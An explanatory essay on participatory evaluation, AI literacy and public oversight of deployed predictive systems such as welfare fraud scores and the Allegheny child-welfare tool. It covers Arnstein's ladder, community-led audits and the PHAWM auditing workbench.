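# Participatory evaluation and AI literacy in the public oversight of deployed AI systems

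## What participatory evaluation, AI literacy and public oversight mean

A benefits-fraud score is a number that a welfare agency's software attaches to each person who receives payments. The agency, or a company it hires, typically builds the software from records of past investigations. The software finds features common among people whom investigators caught and gives high scores to current claimants who share them. Caseworkers then call in the people with the highest scores. These claimants may have to hand over bank statements or explain who else lives with them, and they may never learn that a score led to the interview.

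The agency operates the system and can usually inspect how it works, though a supplier may keep some of the workings secret. The claimant can't inspect it, and auditors, courts and journalists sometimes can, depending on the law and the agency's cooperation. A few cities publish information for everyone. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) cites Helsinki and Amsterdam, which keep public registers of the algorithms they use and let residents send feedback. These registers are useful, but a description of the system doesn't tell a claimant her own score.

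A deployed AI system is one already in use, such as a fraud score that caseworkers apply to real people. Public oversight is scrutiny of such a system by people outside the organisation that runs it, with some means of getting it corrected. Participatory evaluation is one form of oversight, in which users or affected people help decide what to test, do the testing, or interpret the results. AI literacy is the knowledge and skill a person needs to understand, use and critically judge AI systems. Greater literacy could help the public catch more errors and get more of them fixed, but many things can prevent this, and whether it happens is an empirical question.

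### Evaluations, audits and red-teaming

Evaluation is the broadest term and covers any systematic attempt to find out how well a system works, and for whom. An audit is a structured examination of a system's behaviour against stated criteria. An auditor of the fraud score might first set the criterion that honest single parents should not get high scores more often than other honest claimants, then compare the two rates in a sample of closed cases. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to record how it fails. A red team might invent a claimant and change one detail at a time to see which changes raise the score for no good reason.

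An audit with a proper sample can produce a rate, such as the number of wrong flags per thousand honest claimants. Red-teaming normally can't, because the testers search for failures instead of sampling ordinary cases. Forty failures found in an afternoon are real, but the count doesn't show how often claimants run into them.

Ordinary people can take part in either kind of work, but their role matters. Mushkani distinguishes participation that amounts to data collection from shared control over an evaluation's questions, interpretation and use. A claimant who fills in a satisfaction survey supplies data, while one who successfully argues for including the single-parent criterion in the audit helps to evaluate the system. Of the 131 participatory AI projects in Mushkani's catalogue, 57 involve people at the evaluation stage, but Mushkani classes only six as participatory audits. The catalogue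 is based on public documents found through searches, mainly in English and German, so these counts don't show how common such audits are.

Who takes part also matters. An end-user operates a system or reads its output, as the caseworker does in the fraud example. A decision subject, such as the claimant, is a person about whom a system makes or informs a decision, whether or not she uses it. The caseworker sees hundreds of scores but knows little about the lives of the people scored. The claimant has that knowledge about her own life, though she sees at most one score. If an agency tests its software with caseworkers and announces that it has consulted "users", the announcement may be true, but the agency may still have left out everyone the software scores.

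### Where participatory evaluation comes from

Participatory evaluation was used in programme evaluation before it was applied to AI. Programme evaluators assess whether a school scheme, hospital service or aid project does what its funders hoped. In 1998 J. Bradley Cousins and Elizabeth Whitmore divided participatory evaluation into two streams, practical and transformative, which Weaver and Cousins restated a few years later in *Unpacking the Participatory Process*. In their account, practical participatory evaluation is meant to solve problems and support decisions. Trained evaluators work alongside people who run the programme and have the power to change it, on the theory that managers will use findings they helped to produce. Transformative participatory evaluation has political aims. It involves the people the programme is meant to serve and tries to help them understand and change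 the conditions they live under. This makes the group more varied, conflict more common and the evaluation harder to run.

In both streams, evaluators and participants share the technical decisions, so the streams differ mostly in purpose and in who takes part. In a practical evaluation of the fraud score, caseworkers would help find out why the list wastes so many of their interviews. A transformative evaluation would include claimants, who might well ask why the agency scores them at all.

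Weaver and Cousins describe a case from a palliative care unit in Ottawa, which had 45 beds and about 60 volunteers. Management planned to shrink the unit and wanted to know how the volunteers' work should change. It set up a committee of three managers, three volunteers, a nurse and Weaver as evaluator. Together they decided what information they needed, edited the questionnaires and interpreted the answers. The nurse insisted that a survey of volunteers alone would be incomplete, so the committee surveyed the nurses too. At first, the evaluator and a manager tended to answer technical questions quickly between themselves, and one volunteer complained that she felt like a rubber stamp. The committee got over this once it recognised the problem. Nobody had invited patients or their families, who are the closest equivalent to decision subjects in a hospice.

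There is some evidence that the practical approach gets findings used. Global Family Research Project's *Participatory Evaluation*, drawing on a 1995 collection of studies, reports that programmes used the data in their decisions, but that internal politics often influenced how. AcaWiki's *Framing Participatory Evaluation*, a summary of the 1998 chapter, notes that use can also be "symbolic", in which case an organisation uses the findings to persuade others or to reaffirm a decision it has already made.

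Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which writers on participatory AI still cite, is about that worry. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and had seen many meetings that changed nothing. Her ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power people have over the outcome. She called the bottom two nonparticipation, the next three tokenism, and the top three citizen power. The right-hand column below applies each rung to the fraud score.

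| Rung | What people get | What it might look like for a fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on a rubber-stamp committee | Claimants lend their names to the launch |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment for their supposed failings | Claimants who complain get a budgeting class |
| 3. Informing | Facts, flowing one way | The agency posts a leaflet about the score |
| 4. Consultation | A chance to give an opinion | The agency surveys claimants about it |
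| 5. Placation | A right to advise, while officials decide | Two claimants join an advisory panel |
| 6. Partnership | A negotiated share of decisions | Claimants and agency agree the audit criteria together |
| 7. Delegated power | A majority of seats, or a veto | A claimants' panel can suspend the score |
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of the programme | A claimants' organisation runs the checks and decides what software to use |

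Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder simplifies. Neither officials nor residents form a single bloc, real programmes might need 150 rungs, and the same activity can sit on different rungs depending on the motive behind it. The ladder also ranks only power, so a panel with a veto can still run a badly designed test. Consultation is only the fourth rung, but it can turn up something true, as it did in Denver. Planners there assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that those shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead.

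### What counts as AI literacy

The most familiar definition of AI literacy comes from Long and Magerko's *What is AI Literacy?* (2020), which describes a set of competencies that let a person critically evaluate AI, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. Their review of 150 documents produced 17 competencies, grouped under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it, and how people perceive it. Several apply to the benefits claimant. She would need to recognise that AI is involved, know that people make choices when they build such a system, and understand that its training data affects its results. She would not need to write code, since Long and Magerko think most people who deal with AI never will.

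They offered the list as the start of a conversation. It synthesizes what experts think people should know and what people tend to get wrong, but it includes no test of whether someone with all 17 competencies does any better when faced with a wrong decision. The list includes being able to discuss accountability as an ethical issue, but it omits knowing how to lodge an objection, which matters for oversight.

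Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's note on the July amendments to the EU's AI Act, explains that companies and public bodies that supply or use AI must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate systems for them. This focus on organisations contrasts with Long and Magerko, though not completely, because the Act's definition of AI literacy, as adopted in 2024, also names "affected persons". The duty itself covers only people on the operating side, so an agency could meet it by training all its caseworkers without teaching claimants anything.

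### From understanding to correction

The hope that AI literacy improves oversight depends on five steps in sequence. A person understands roughly how a system works, notices that an output is wrong, can explain why, and finds a channel for the objection, and then someone with authority responds.

Every link in the chain matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links holds 70% of the time, independently of the others. Then only about one wrong output in six gets a response (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A course that made the first link certain would raise that share only to 0.24, and if nobody with authority ever responds, the share is zero however good the course is. Real links are surely not independent, since a person who understands the system should find it easier to explain what went wrong. The case for teaching depends on how strong that spillover is.

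The most basic failure of understanding is not knowing that an AI system is in use. Long and Magerko report that users often don't recognise AI on the platforms they use every day. People who do know about a system form informal theories of how it works and act on them, whether or not they are accurate. For example, a claimant who was picked by an AI system but believes a caseworker chose her out of spite will complain about the caseworker rather than the system.

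**Noticing** a failure depends on how visible it is. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 people in the United States short scenarios about a fictional chatbot, each built around one or more of 12 kinds of failure. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in the output, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of those that arise earlier, such as problems in how developers collect and use data. Because the scenarios were imagined, the survey can't show how often people catch real failures. Failures are probably harder to notice in a fraud score. A chatbot's user can at least read the answer, but a bias against single parents appears only when someone compares many scores. No single claimant can do that, which is a strong argument for evaluating in groups.

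The caseworker has to notice errors as well, and can fail in two ways. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, as when the software flags an honest claimant and the caseworker stops her payments without checking. Under-reliance means rejecting an output when it is right, as when the software correctly flags a duplicate payment and a caseworker who is tired of false alarms closes the file. A course that only makes people more suspicious would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Researchers therefore use sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people distinguish wrong outputs from right ones, separately from how readily they object in general.

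Explaining why something is harmful or unfair takes vocabulary, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the public may lack the words and knowledge to report the AI harms it encounters. Arnstein describes a similar problem outside AI. At a planning meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black residents noticed that the city proposed four small playgrounds for the white half of a neighbourhood and two for the black half. An official replied with a long technical account of land costs. Most of the residents didn't follow it, and they endorsed the plan, although federal observers could see that fairer options existed within the budget. The example shows that people can notice unfairness without understanding the technical details, but the residents had no answer to the official's argument.

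**Finding a channel** is the step from a grievance to contestation, which means objecting to a decision before someone who can review and change it. A feedback form doesn't qualify if nobody with that power reads it. Long and Magerko wrote in 2020 that people subject to life-altering AI decisions, such as those in hiring, often had no way to report an error or learn the reasons for a decision. European data protection law gave them a right to challenge such decisions, but the right remained difficult to use.

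**A response from someone with authority** is the link that the person objecting controls least, and the one where Arnstein's evidence is bleakest. Only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities came to share significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so only after angry demands. In Philadelphia, the city called a hasty meeting and asked community leaders to endorse an application of more than 400 pages. A community spokesman threatened a neighbourhood protest unless residents got time to read it. They got a couple of weeks and rewrote the section on citizen participation, which the city put into the application word for word. Their organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, a veto over plans before they reached the city council, and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own planners and technicians. Reading the application helped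 the residents make a precise request, but they had to threaten a protest to get time to read it.

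## Deciding what participants may examine and change

As in Philadelphia, what participants can achieve in an evaluation of an AI system depends heavily on the terms set at the start. The convener should settle six things in writing before inviting anyone: which decision the results can alter, when people join, who sets the questions, what participants may see, who takes part and for what pay, and who must respond to the findings. Early choices limit later ones. For example, recruiting forty claimants to examine a fraud score achieves little if the agency has just renewed the software contract for five years.

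### Setting the terms

An agency might let participants change only details, such as the letter that calls a claimant to an interview. The agency can act on their feedback within weeks, and people often give better answers about something concrete. For *Going public*, an Ada Lovelace Institute study of commercial AI labs, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed a practitioner who got much clearer feedback when working towards a definite product. Another recalled a general discussion of AI's benefits and harms that lacked focus and that the company thought had no useful effect.

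At the other extreme, participants may examine whether the agency should use the score at all. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on healthcare AI, argues for giving communities real authority over evaluation criteria, success metrics and deployment decisions. The best reason for going this far is that some people object to the system itself, and letting them discuss only its details reduces their objection to a list of small improvements. But a promise the agency can't keep is worse than a narrow remit, so if the law requires the agency to score claims, it should say so in the invitation.

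A project can give participants a limited role and be honest about it. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, a randomised trial, describes its public contribution as consultative. Three people with experience of surgery checked the patient materials for clarity and relevance. After the main analysis, a panel of six discussed what the results meant for patients, and the researchers revised their discussion section in response.

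People can join before anyone has defined the problem, during testing, or once there are results to interpret. Those who join late have something definite to react to and give up less time, but they tend to change how the work is done more than its purpose. In *If the funders said to me*, an interview study of researchers who involve the public, one researcher added therapy sessions and changed who could enrol, while another admitted that no patient had changed the aim of her research questions. According to *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026), participation in AI typically starts too late, after others have settled the problem and the criteria for success. Claimants can still join the evaluation of a deployed system before anyone decides what will count as a failure.

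Participation can also end too early. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, describes projects in which communities help design a system but lose their say at launch, even though new data, updates and wider use keep changing it.

Methods of participation differ in who sets the questions. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) compares nine traditions of participation. In social choice methods, people rank options that experts have written. This works with large numbers of people and gives results that anyone can add up, but people can't choose something that isn't on the list. In deliberation, smaller groups hear evidence and argue, so they can change their minds. In participatory action research, participants help write the research questions and design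 the study, which takes longest and gives them the most control. For a fraud score, a sensible mixture would be a fixed set of checks, repeated every year so that the results are comparable, plus a share of the testing budget for questions that claimants write.

A broad remit often fails because participants lack access to what they need to examine. The simplest option is to let them submit invented cases and see the scores, which protects other people's privacy but reveals little about causes. Case records and training data reveal more, though someone has to remove personal details and help participants read them. The difference can be large. For years the Chicago Police Department published only its own summaries of complaints against officers, which nobody could check without the complaints themselves. Megan Price, who directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), recounts in HRDAG's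 *The Data are Clear* (2025) that getting the complaints took a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a local journalism organisation, and a federal judge's order in 2020.

Recruitment depends on whose knowledge the evaluation needs. A random sample of residents should reflect the range of opinion in a city, so it suits questions about what the public will accept, but it is a poor way to find people the system has harmed. Suppose 3% of residents claim a benefit and the software flags 5% of claimants. A random panel of 100 would contain three claimants on average, and most panels would contain nobody the software had flagged. Charities and advice workers are easier to reach and know many cases, but they are proxies for the people affected. Delgado and colleagues found that AI projects often rely on such proxies, and that some use software to simulate the people concerned.

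Claimants who take part should be paid, as the agency's staff are. *10 recommendations for strengthening citizen science for improved societal and ecological outcomes* calls for grants with money set aside for participants' time and for tax rules that don't discourage participation. Convenors should also check that the payment won't reduce claimants' benefits.

Finally, a named official must, at a minimum, reply to the findings in writing by a fixed date and give reasons for rejecting any of them. This requires few resources and leaves the decision with someone whom voters or courts can hold responsible. A stronger version suspends the system until an outside body agrees to its use. That gives participants leverage, but it is slower and gives power to an unelected panel. The worst arrangement is to have no named person, which Groves and colleagues found common in companies, where interviewees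 often couldn't tell who was responsible for participation.

### The scientific case for involving the public

In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, a perspective article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Matias and Price (2025) argue that involving the public can improve the results of scientists and developers. Price has met many who accept the ethical argument for public involvement but fear that it will degrade their results. J. Nathan Matias, who founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Price identify five parts of a quantitative evaluation where the public can help.

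Matias and Price use "equipoise" to mean a state in which people who disagree or are unsure what to do commit to a shared process and agree to accept its outcome. They draw examples from truth commissions and from the rules for allocating donor organs, where the parties have competing interests. In the fraud case, claimants and the agency would agree beforehand how large a difference in wrong flags counts as unfair. If the agency picks the threshold after seeing the figures, claimants have little reason to accept the result.

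Measurement goes wrong when a number is taken to represent something it doesn't. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) gives the example of a health service that treats falling costs as a sign of better health. Costs also fall when sick people stop going to the doctor, which patients are well placed to notice. In Chicago, the Invisible Institute organised hundreds of volunteers to read and categorise police complaints. Two data specialists then trained a model on the volunteers' labels and used it to sort the rest. Some incidents that volunteers had labelled as sexual assault or rape appeared in the department's summaries as something more routine, such as an improper search. The official system allowed only one category per complaint, which helped to hide these allegations.

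Explanation means working out why a system behaves as it does. In a field experiment on Reddit, community members helped test hypotheses, which led to a theory of how people's fact-checking affects the site's recommendation algorithm. Users' behaviour is part of the mechanism, so reading the code wouldn't have been enough.

Inference is the step from data to a general claim, and HRDAG's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a risk score that child welfare staff use in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The original evaluation relied on a statistic called AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen family with the outcome the tool predicts has a higher score than a randomly chosen family without it:

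AUC = P(score of a family with the outcome > score of a family without it)

A good average can hide a lopsided pattern, as invented figures show. Suppose the four kinds of pair below are equally common.

| Family with the outcome | Family without it | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 80% |
| White | White | 80% |
| Black | White | 95% |
| White | Black | 65% |

HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union reanalysed the Allegheny tool and found a ranking bias against Black families that its respectable-looking overall AUC of 0.80 did not show. The tool ranked Black families without the outcome above white families with it in 35% of comparisons. With the races reversed, this happened in only 5%.

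Interpretation is about what a finding means and what should follow from it. Although no one had set out to measure it, the Chicago volunteers noticed how often people complained that police hadn't responded to a missing-person report. Two of the project's researchers, trina reynolds-tyler and Sarah Conway, then investigated how the department handles such reports and won a Pulitzer Prize.

Matias and Price also answer four common objections, drawing on the literature on participatory science and their own cases. One objection is that lessons from a single community may not generalise. If AI systems adapt to their social setting, as Matias and Price assume, laboratory results may not generalise either. For example, a score that performs well on last year's files may perform differently once caseworkers start to trust it.

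A second worry is that participants will be subjective because they have a stake in the outcome. The police department had a stake too, and its summaries were also judgements. The volunteers' labels are useful because anyone can reread a complaint and check whether it alleges an assault. Other questions, such as whether a difference in error rates is tolerable, can't be checked this way. Participants' interests will affect their answers to these, so the convenor should record who held which view.

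Matias and Price note that volunteers can produce robust data when they find the work meaningful. They add that debriefing participants can save a study, because users may notice a mid-study platform change that the researchers missed. A convenor can also run a simple reliability check by giving the same cases to several people and reporting how often they agree.

The objection about cost is harder to answer. The Chicago model extended the volunteers' work to far more complaints than they could read, but someone still had to organise hundreds of people. The OECD post, whose author works on projects in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, reports that travel, translation and payment in Malawi cost more than a typical AI development budget, and describes the expense as an investment against rejection of the system. That may be right, but an agency with a small budget would do better to examine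 one decision thoroughly than to hold many meetings that try to cover everything.

HRDAG's title overstates the evidence. Much of that evidence comes from projects that Matias, Price or their organisations worked on, and successful cases can't show how often participation helps. HRDAG's account of the Allegheny work also leaves unclear how much of the finding came from the public and how much from statisticians. A better test would run the same evaluation with and without participants and compare the findings. Chicago comes closest to this, because the official categories and the volunteers' labels describe the same complaints.

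### How organisations involve people in practice

The OECD post cites a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives, the vast majority of which gave communities no real decision-making power. This appears to be the study by Delgado and colleagues, who analysed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI and interviewed 12 of the researchers involved. Most of the projects asked people about particular settings of a system and kept the main design decisions for the researchers. The interviewees often wanted to share more power but lacked the time or money. Since these researchers had chosen the label "participatory", AI development as a whole is probably less participatory than the sample suggests.

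*Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, a systematic review of cancer tools, found that studies mostly judged participation by usability and acceptability. Few studies examined fairness or accountability, and patients had little part in selecting training data or validating models.

The best figures on commercial practice come from Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They surveyed 130 AI practitioners, 99 through the research platform Prolific and the rest through their own online networks, and asked most questions about one system that each person had worked on. They also interviewed ten of the respondents for roughly an hour each. Of those surveyed, 28% thought their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. This means that at least about six in seven of those who thought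 their system affected the public had not involved it. While 32% thought their system affected people who don't use it, only 11% had involved any of these people. By comparison, 58% had involved typical end-users.

Statistical tests found no evidence that practitioners were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. But 4% of 130 is only about five people, so the tests could easily have missed a real link. The respondents were mostly men in the UK. The recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who already cared about it and made the figures too high.

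Kallina and colleagues also read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, 26 of which recommend involvement as a way to rebalance decision power. But only 11% of the practitioners listed giving agency to affected people as a motive, while 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs. In 44% of cases, the development team helped decide who would take part, and senior executives and internal lawyers each did so in 35%. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with users or affected people. Most outside involvement came late in development, when there was something to demonstrate. This is compatible with the OECD post's criticism that participation clusters early, because the post uses "early" to mean before launch.

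Groves and colleagues help to explain these results. Between September 2022 and January 2023 they interviewed nine practitioners at commercial labs and three outside experts. Interviewees thought participation was good, but said it cost a lot, brought little recognition inside the company and was hard to organise for general-purpose products with no obvious group of affected people. When labs did seek outside views, they usually asked subject specialists. One interviewee remembered an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The interviews are now old, and according to the OECD post every major lab holds some form of public consultation, though that does not show whether participants have gained any power.

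Critics call participation cosmetic, or "participation washing," when an organization claims to include people but doesn't let them affect anything. Gilman argues in *Democratizing AI*, written for the research institute Data & Society, that participation adds legitimacy because people trust processes they understand and influence, though a badly designed process can backfire. Besides wasting participants' time, an agency that gives them no influence can still claim this legitimacy by citing the consultation as a reason to deploy a system they opposed.

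### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced a tool that scores a family's risk when someone phones the child welfare hotline to report possible maltreatment. Staff decide whether to look into the report. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined 22 documents about three public systems, including eight about this tool. They coded the documents for whose voice appears, in what words, and which known objections are missing.

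In a 2019 list of questions and answers, the county describes community engagement as "a priority for the County throughout the project". The county counts six meetings about the tool, including three early meetings to collect feedback from key external stakeholders. A 2018 process evaluation lists the stakeholders as agency staff and leaders, caseworkers, supervisors, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents lists families whose records feed the tool as participants.

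The record does include a question about whether the tool would collect or share new data on families. Presenters explained that it used only data the county already held. In a 2019 study with affected families, Brown and colleagues documented a more basic objection, that such tools treat poverty itself as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena found no official document recording that the county had received, considered or rejected this objection. They call the general pattern a "legibility trap", in which an institution decides in advance what kinds of input it will record, such as attendance figures and feedback on features, and so has nowhere to record an objection to the whole project.

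The county also has reasonable arguments for its approach. It held an open procurement, obtained an outside ethical review and had both the process and the effects of the tool evaluated, which it presents as a model of responsible practice. The ethical reviewers argued that it would be wrong not to use the most accurate measure of risk available, since children suffer when staff miss real danger. Consulting caseworkers also made sense. Cheng and colleagues, whose 2022 study Pandey and Saxena cite, found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which staff took up reports about Black and white children, and that workers' judgement reduced it to 9%. Critics can examine the county's documents only because the county made them public.

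None of this answers the families' objection. The county can measure how accurately poverty and other records predict an outcome, but that doesn't settle whether it should hold poverty against a family, and the ethical review didn't address that question.

Pandey and Saxena's evidence also has limits. Some parents may have attended the meetings without being recorded as parents. All eight Allegheny documents are official or commissioned, so the set includes no local community document for comparison. The study by Brown and colleagues appeared three years after launch, so its absence from the earlier documents proves little, though its absence from the county's 2024 evaluation is harder to excuse. Rhema Vaithianathan, one of that study's co-authors, had also led the report on the tool's development, so the objection did reach someone who had helped to build the tool, even if the county never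 wrote down an answer.

Pandey and Saxena conclude that good facilitation can't fix this and that participants need legal authority from outside the agency. They say that one case of real accountability without such authority would refute their conclusion. *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science* describes a possible case, the revision of an algorithm that ranks homeless people for housing. Front-line workers and Black people who had been homeless held decision-making roles in the project. They had a far larger role than Allegheny's families did, but helping to revise an algorithm is different from being able to hold an agency to account once the algorithm is in use.

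### Telling consultation from influence

An outsider usually has to judge from documents. The number of meetings is the most prominent figure in them, but it is among the least informative. The table lists better things to check.

| What to check | Suggests consultation | Suggests influence |
|---|---|---|
| The invitation | It asks for views in general | It names the decision, who will make it and when |
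| The attendance list | It counts "stakeholders" together | It counts decision subjects separately from staff and charities |
| The test plan | The operator wrote it before anyone joined | Drafts show questions that participants added or removed |
| The minutes | They list topics | They record objections, including calls to stop using the system |
| The response | The operator thanks people for their input | The operator answers each finding and gives reasons for refusals |
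| The rules | The operator may ignore the findings | An outside body can delay or block use |
| The following year | Nothing happens | The operator reports again, to the same people |

The last two rows draw on Oakland, California, where Pandey and Saxena found the strongest arrangement among their three cases. Before the city acquires surveillance technology, its council must consider the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. The rule existed before any particular consultation, the commission is independent of the police, the burden of proof is on the city, and the police must report every year. Even so, campaigners sued, alleging that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents that the commission requested. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue those requests. In Detroit, a similar ordinance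 lets the police continue or expand surveillance in "exigent circumstances", which the police define. An outsider should therefore check for funding and exceptions as well as formal powers.

No single sign proves whether participants had influence. An operator may announce a change that it had already planned, so dated drafts are better evidence than a list of improvements in the final report. A lack of changes does not prove that participation failed, because participants may examine a system and find it acceptable, or affect people's thinking in ways that leave no trace. Ten of the researchers interviewed for *If the funders said to me* believed that public involvement had shaped how they thought, but had trouble explaining how. A convenor can make influence easier to judge by asking the operator to record its plans for the system before the first session, and by publishing that record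 with the findings.

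## Auditing a prediction or ranking system with people who have no AI training

A predictive system estimates something about a person that nobody knows yet, such as whether she will need emergency hospital care this year. A ranking system puts items in order, as a search engine does. People can audit either kind without reading code, because auditing mostly means deciding what counts as a failure and checking how often it happens. This differs from the outside testing that companies usually do. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, the most common ways of involving outsiders were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%). A usability test can show whether a nurse understands the score on her screen, but it doesn't check whether the score is right.

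Users audited systems informally before researchers organised such audits. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) recounts how users of search engines, review sites and translation tools uncovered biases that expert auditors had missed. In 2021 Twitter invited the public to look for biases in its image-cropping algorithm. In 2022 Lam and colleagues presented "end-user audits" and IndieLabel, a tool that lets ordinary users flag possible biases and write reports for the people who can act on them.

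Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies, all of whom had tried auditing with users. The practitioners wanted to learn how users experience errors, to find problems their own teams had overlooked, and to collect evidence for arguments inside the company. Three had started such audits on their own initiative to get that evidence. The practitioners found it hard to recruit people with the relevant experience and to guide them without steering them towards problems the team already knew about.

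Combining users' answers was also difficult, especially for classifiers, which sort items into categories such as acceptable and hateful. Suppose ten people read a comment that a hate-speech filter let through. Eight see nothing wrong, but two, who belong to the group the comment mocks, recognise an insult. A majority vote would count the filter as correct. Deng and colleagues warn that such votes can hide the bias the audit is meant to find, so auditors should report the answers of affected groups separately.

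### The PHAWM method and workbench

Seven UK universities, led by Glasgow, are trying to turn such audits into a repeatable procedure through the Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies project (PHAWM). In February 2026 the project released a free, open-source workbench and a framework for using it. The table lists the seven steps of an audit. Its middle column follows the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026), and the right-hand column contains suggestions for what a convenor should have at the end of each step.

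| Step | What happens in the workbench | What the convenor should have |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the system | The "audit instigator", who starts the audit, describes the system in plain language and invites users and affected people | A one-page description that participants can explain back |
| Elicit harms and benefits | Participants relate the system to their own lives and list good and bad impacts | A list in the participants' own words |
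| Choose what to test | Participants align the audit with their own concerns | A short list, with reasons for what they left out |
| Turn each choice into a measure | Participants create metrics with guidance from the tool | A calculation that two people would do the same way |
| Inspect data or outputs | Participants assess the system against their metrics | Counts as well as percentages |
| Judge the result | The system passes or fails each participant's criteria | A verdict against a limit that participants set beforehand |
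| Write it up | The instigator gathers the results and can draw up an action plan | A dated report that includes disagreements |

The instigator controls the last step, so whether the findings lead to any change still depends on the terms agreed at the start. The announcement also gives no results from completed audits, so it can't show whether people find more with the workbench than they would with a good facilitator and a spreadsheet.

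*Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, by O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson, describes an early version of the framework as a clickable diagram. Auditors first choose whether the system is predictive or generative (producing text, images or other content), then whether their access is transparent, translucent or opaque, which determines the tactics they can use. Auditors with full access can count errors in past records, while those auditing an opaque system may have to rely on invented cases.

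O'Hara and colleagues prefer the word "event" to "harm", which they consider too subjective. An event is something the system triggers that may affect someone. Auditors can rate how likely it is, how large its effect is, and whether the effect is good or bad. For example, a score might lead a doctor to call a patient in early, which one patient might welcome and another resent. In a workshop, it is probably easier to ask people what could go well or badly and translate their answers into events later.

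### Explaining the system and collecting concerns

The main evidence on how much help such auditors need comes from PHAWM's own workshops. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of co-design workshops, in which future users of a tool help to design it. According to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), the 17 participants were patient representatives, teachers and parents without AI expertise. They were asked to identify the possible impacts of two applications, work out how to measure them, and suggest how an auditing tool should work.

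One application was SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), which the Scottish health service uses to predict emergency hospital admissions over the next year. The other was the School Attachment Monitor (SAM), a prototype that analyses recordings of children to help specialists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers. These were design sessions, so they show what people can contribute to an audit but not whether SPARRA or SAM would pass one.

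*Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on three two-hour SPARRA workshops in late 2024. The 12 participants said they would need a lot of information for an audit, including privacy and sustainability policies and details about data and performance. Giving people all of this at once would overwhelm them. A convenor could start with what the system predicts, which records it uses, who sees the score and what that person can do about it, then provide other documents as participants ask for them.

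In the first workshop, participants filled in a matrix of who SPARRA might affect and whether each effect would be good or bad. They found it fairly easy to name harms but harder to state them precisely, and the facilitators condensed their suggestions into a list of seven. In the full study, the researchers initially concentrated on risks, but the participants insisted on recording benefits too. Benefits matter to the verdict because a tool that finds many sick people early may be worth keeping and repairing despite a serious flaw.

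Participants in the study named impacts that current taxonomies of AI risk and harm don't include. Eva Fringi, one of the study's lead authors, added that some of the issues participants raised didn't seem to have occurred to the applications' developers. This is good evidence that a standard checklist is incomplete, but the later steps of an audit are necessary to establish whether the new harms happen and how common they are.

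Participants in the SPARRA workshops nevertheless thought that an existing taxonomy would help them. It is probably best to hand it out after they have listed their own concerns, so that they can use it to check for omissions without it shaping their initial list.

### Choosing what to test

In the second SPARRA workshop, participants rated each of the seven harms for likelihood and impact. The ratings were close, but one harm clearly ranked highest: "Inaccurate scores for patients with low resource access can lead to untimely diagnoses."

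Averaging such ratings can hide a concern that only a few people have reason to hold. Suppose that two of twelve participants speak English as a second language and rate the harm of missed diagnoses in their group at 5 out of 5, while the other ten rate it at 2. The average is 2.5, so this harm ranks below a mild nuisance that everyone rates at 3. A convenor should therefore show the highest ratings next to the averages and ask the people who gave them to explain. *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for audit tools that support deliberation and reasoning about trade-offs.

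Some important harms will be impossible to test with the available records. The report should still list them as untested, because leaving them out would make the system look safer than anyone knows it to be.

### Turning a worry into a measure

Participants struggled most with measurement. They felt daunted by devising measures on their own, but responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier metrics. In the SPARRA workshops, facilitators explained some common measures, including those already used for SPARRA, then asked people to devise their own, first individually and then in groups. This took a long time, and the resulting measures were often only loosely connected to the harm.

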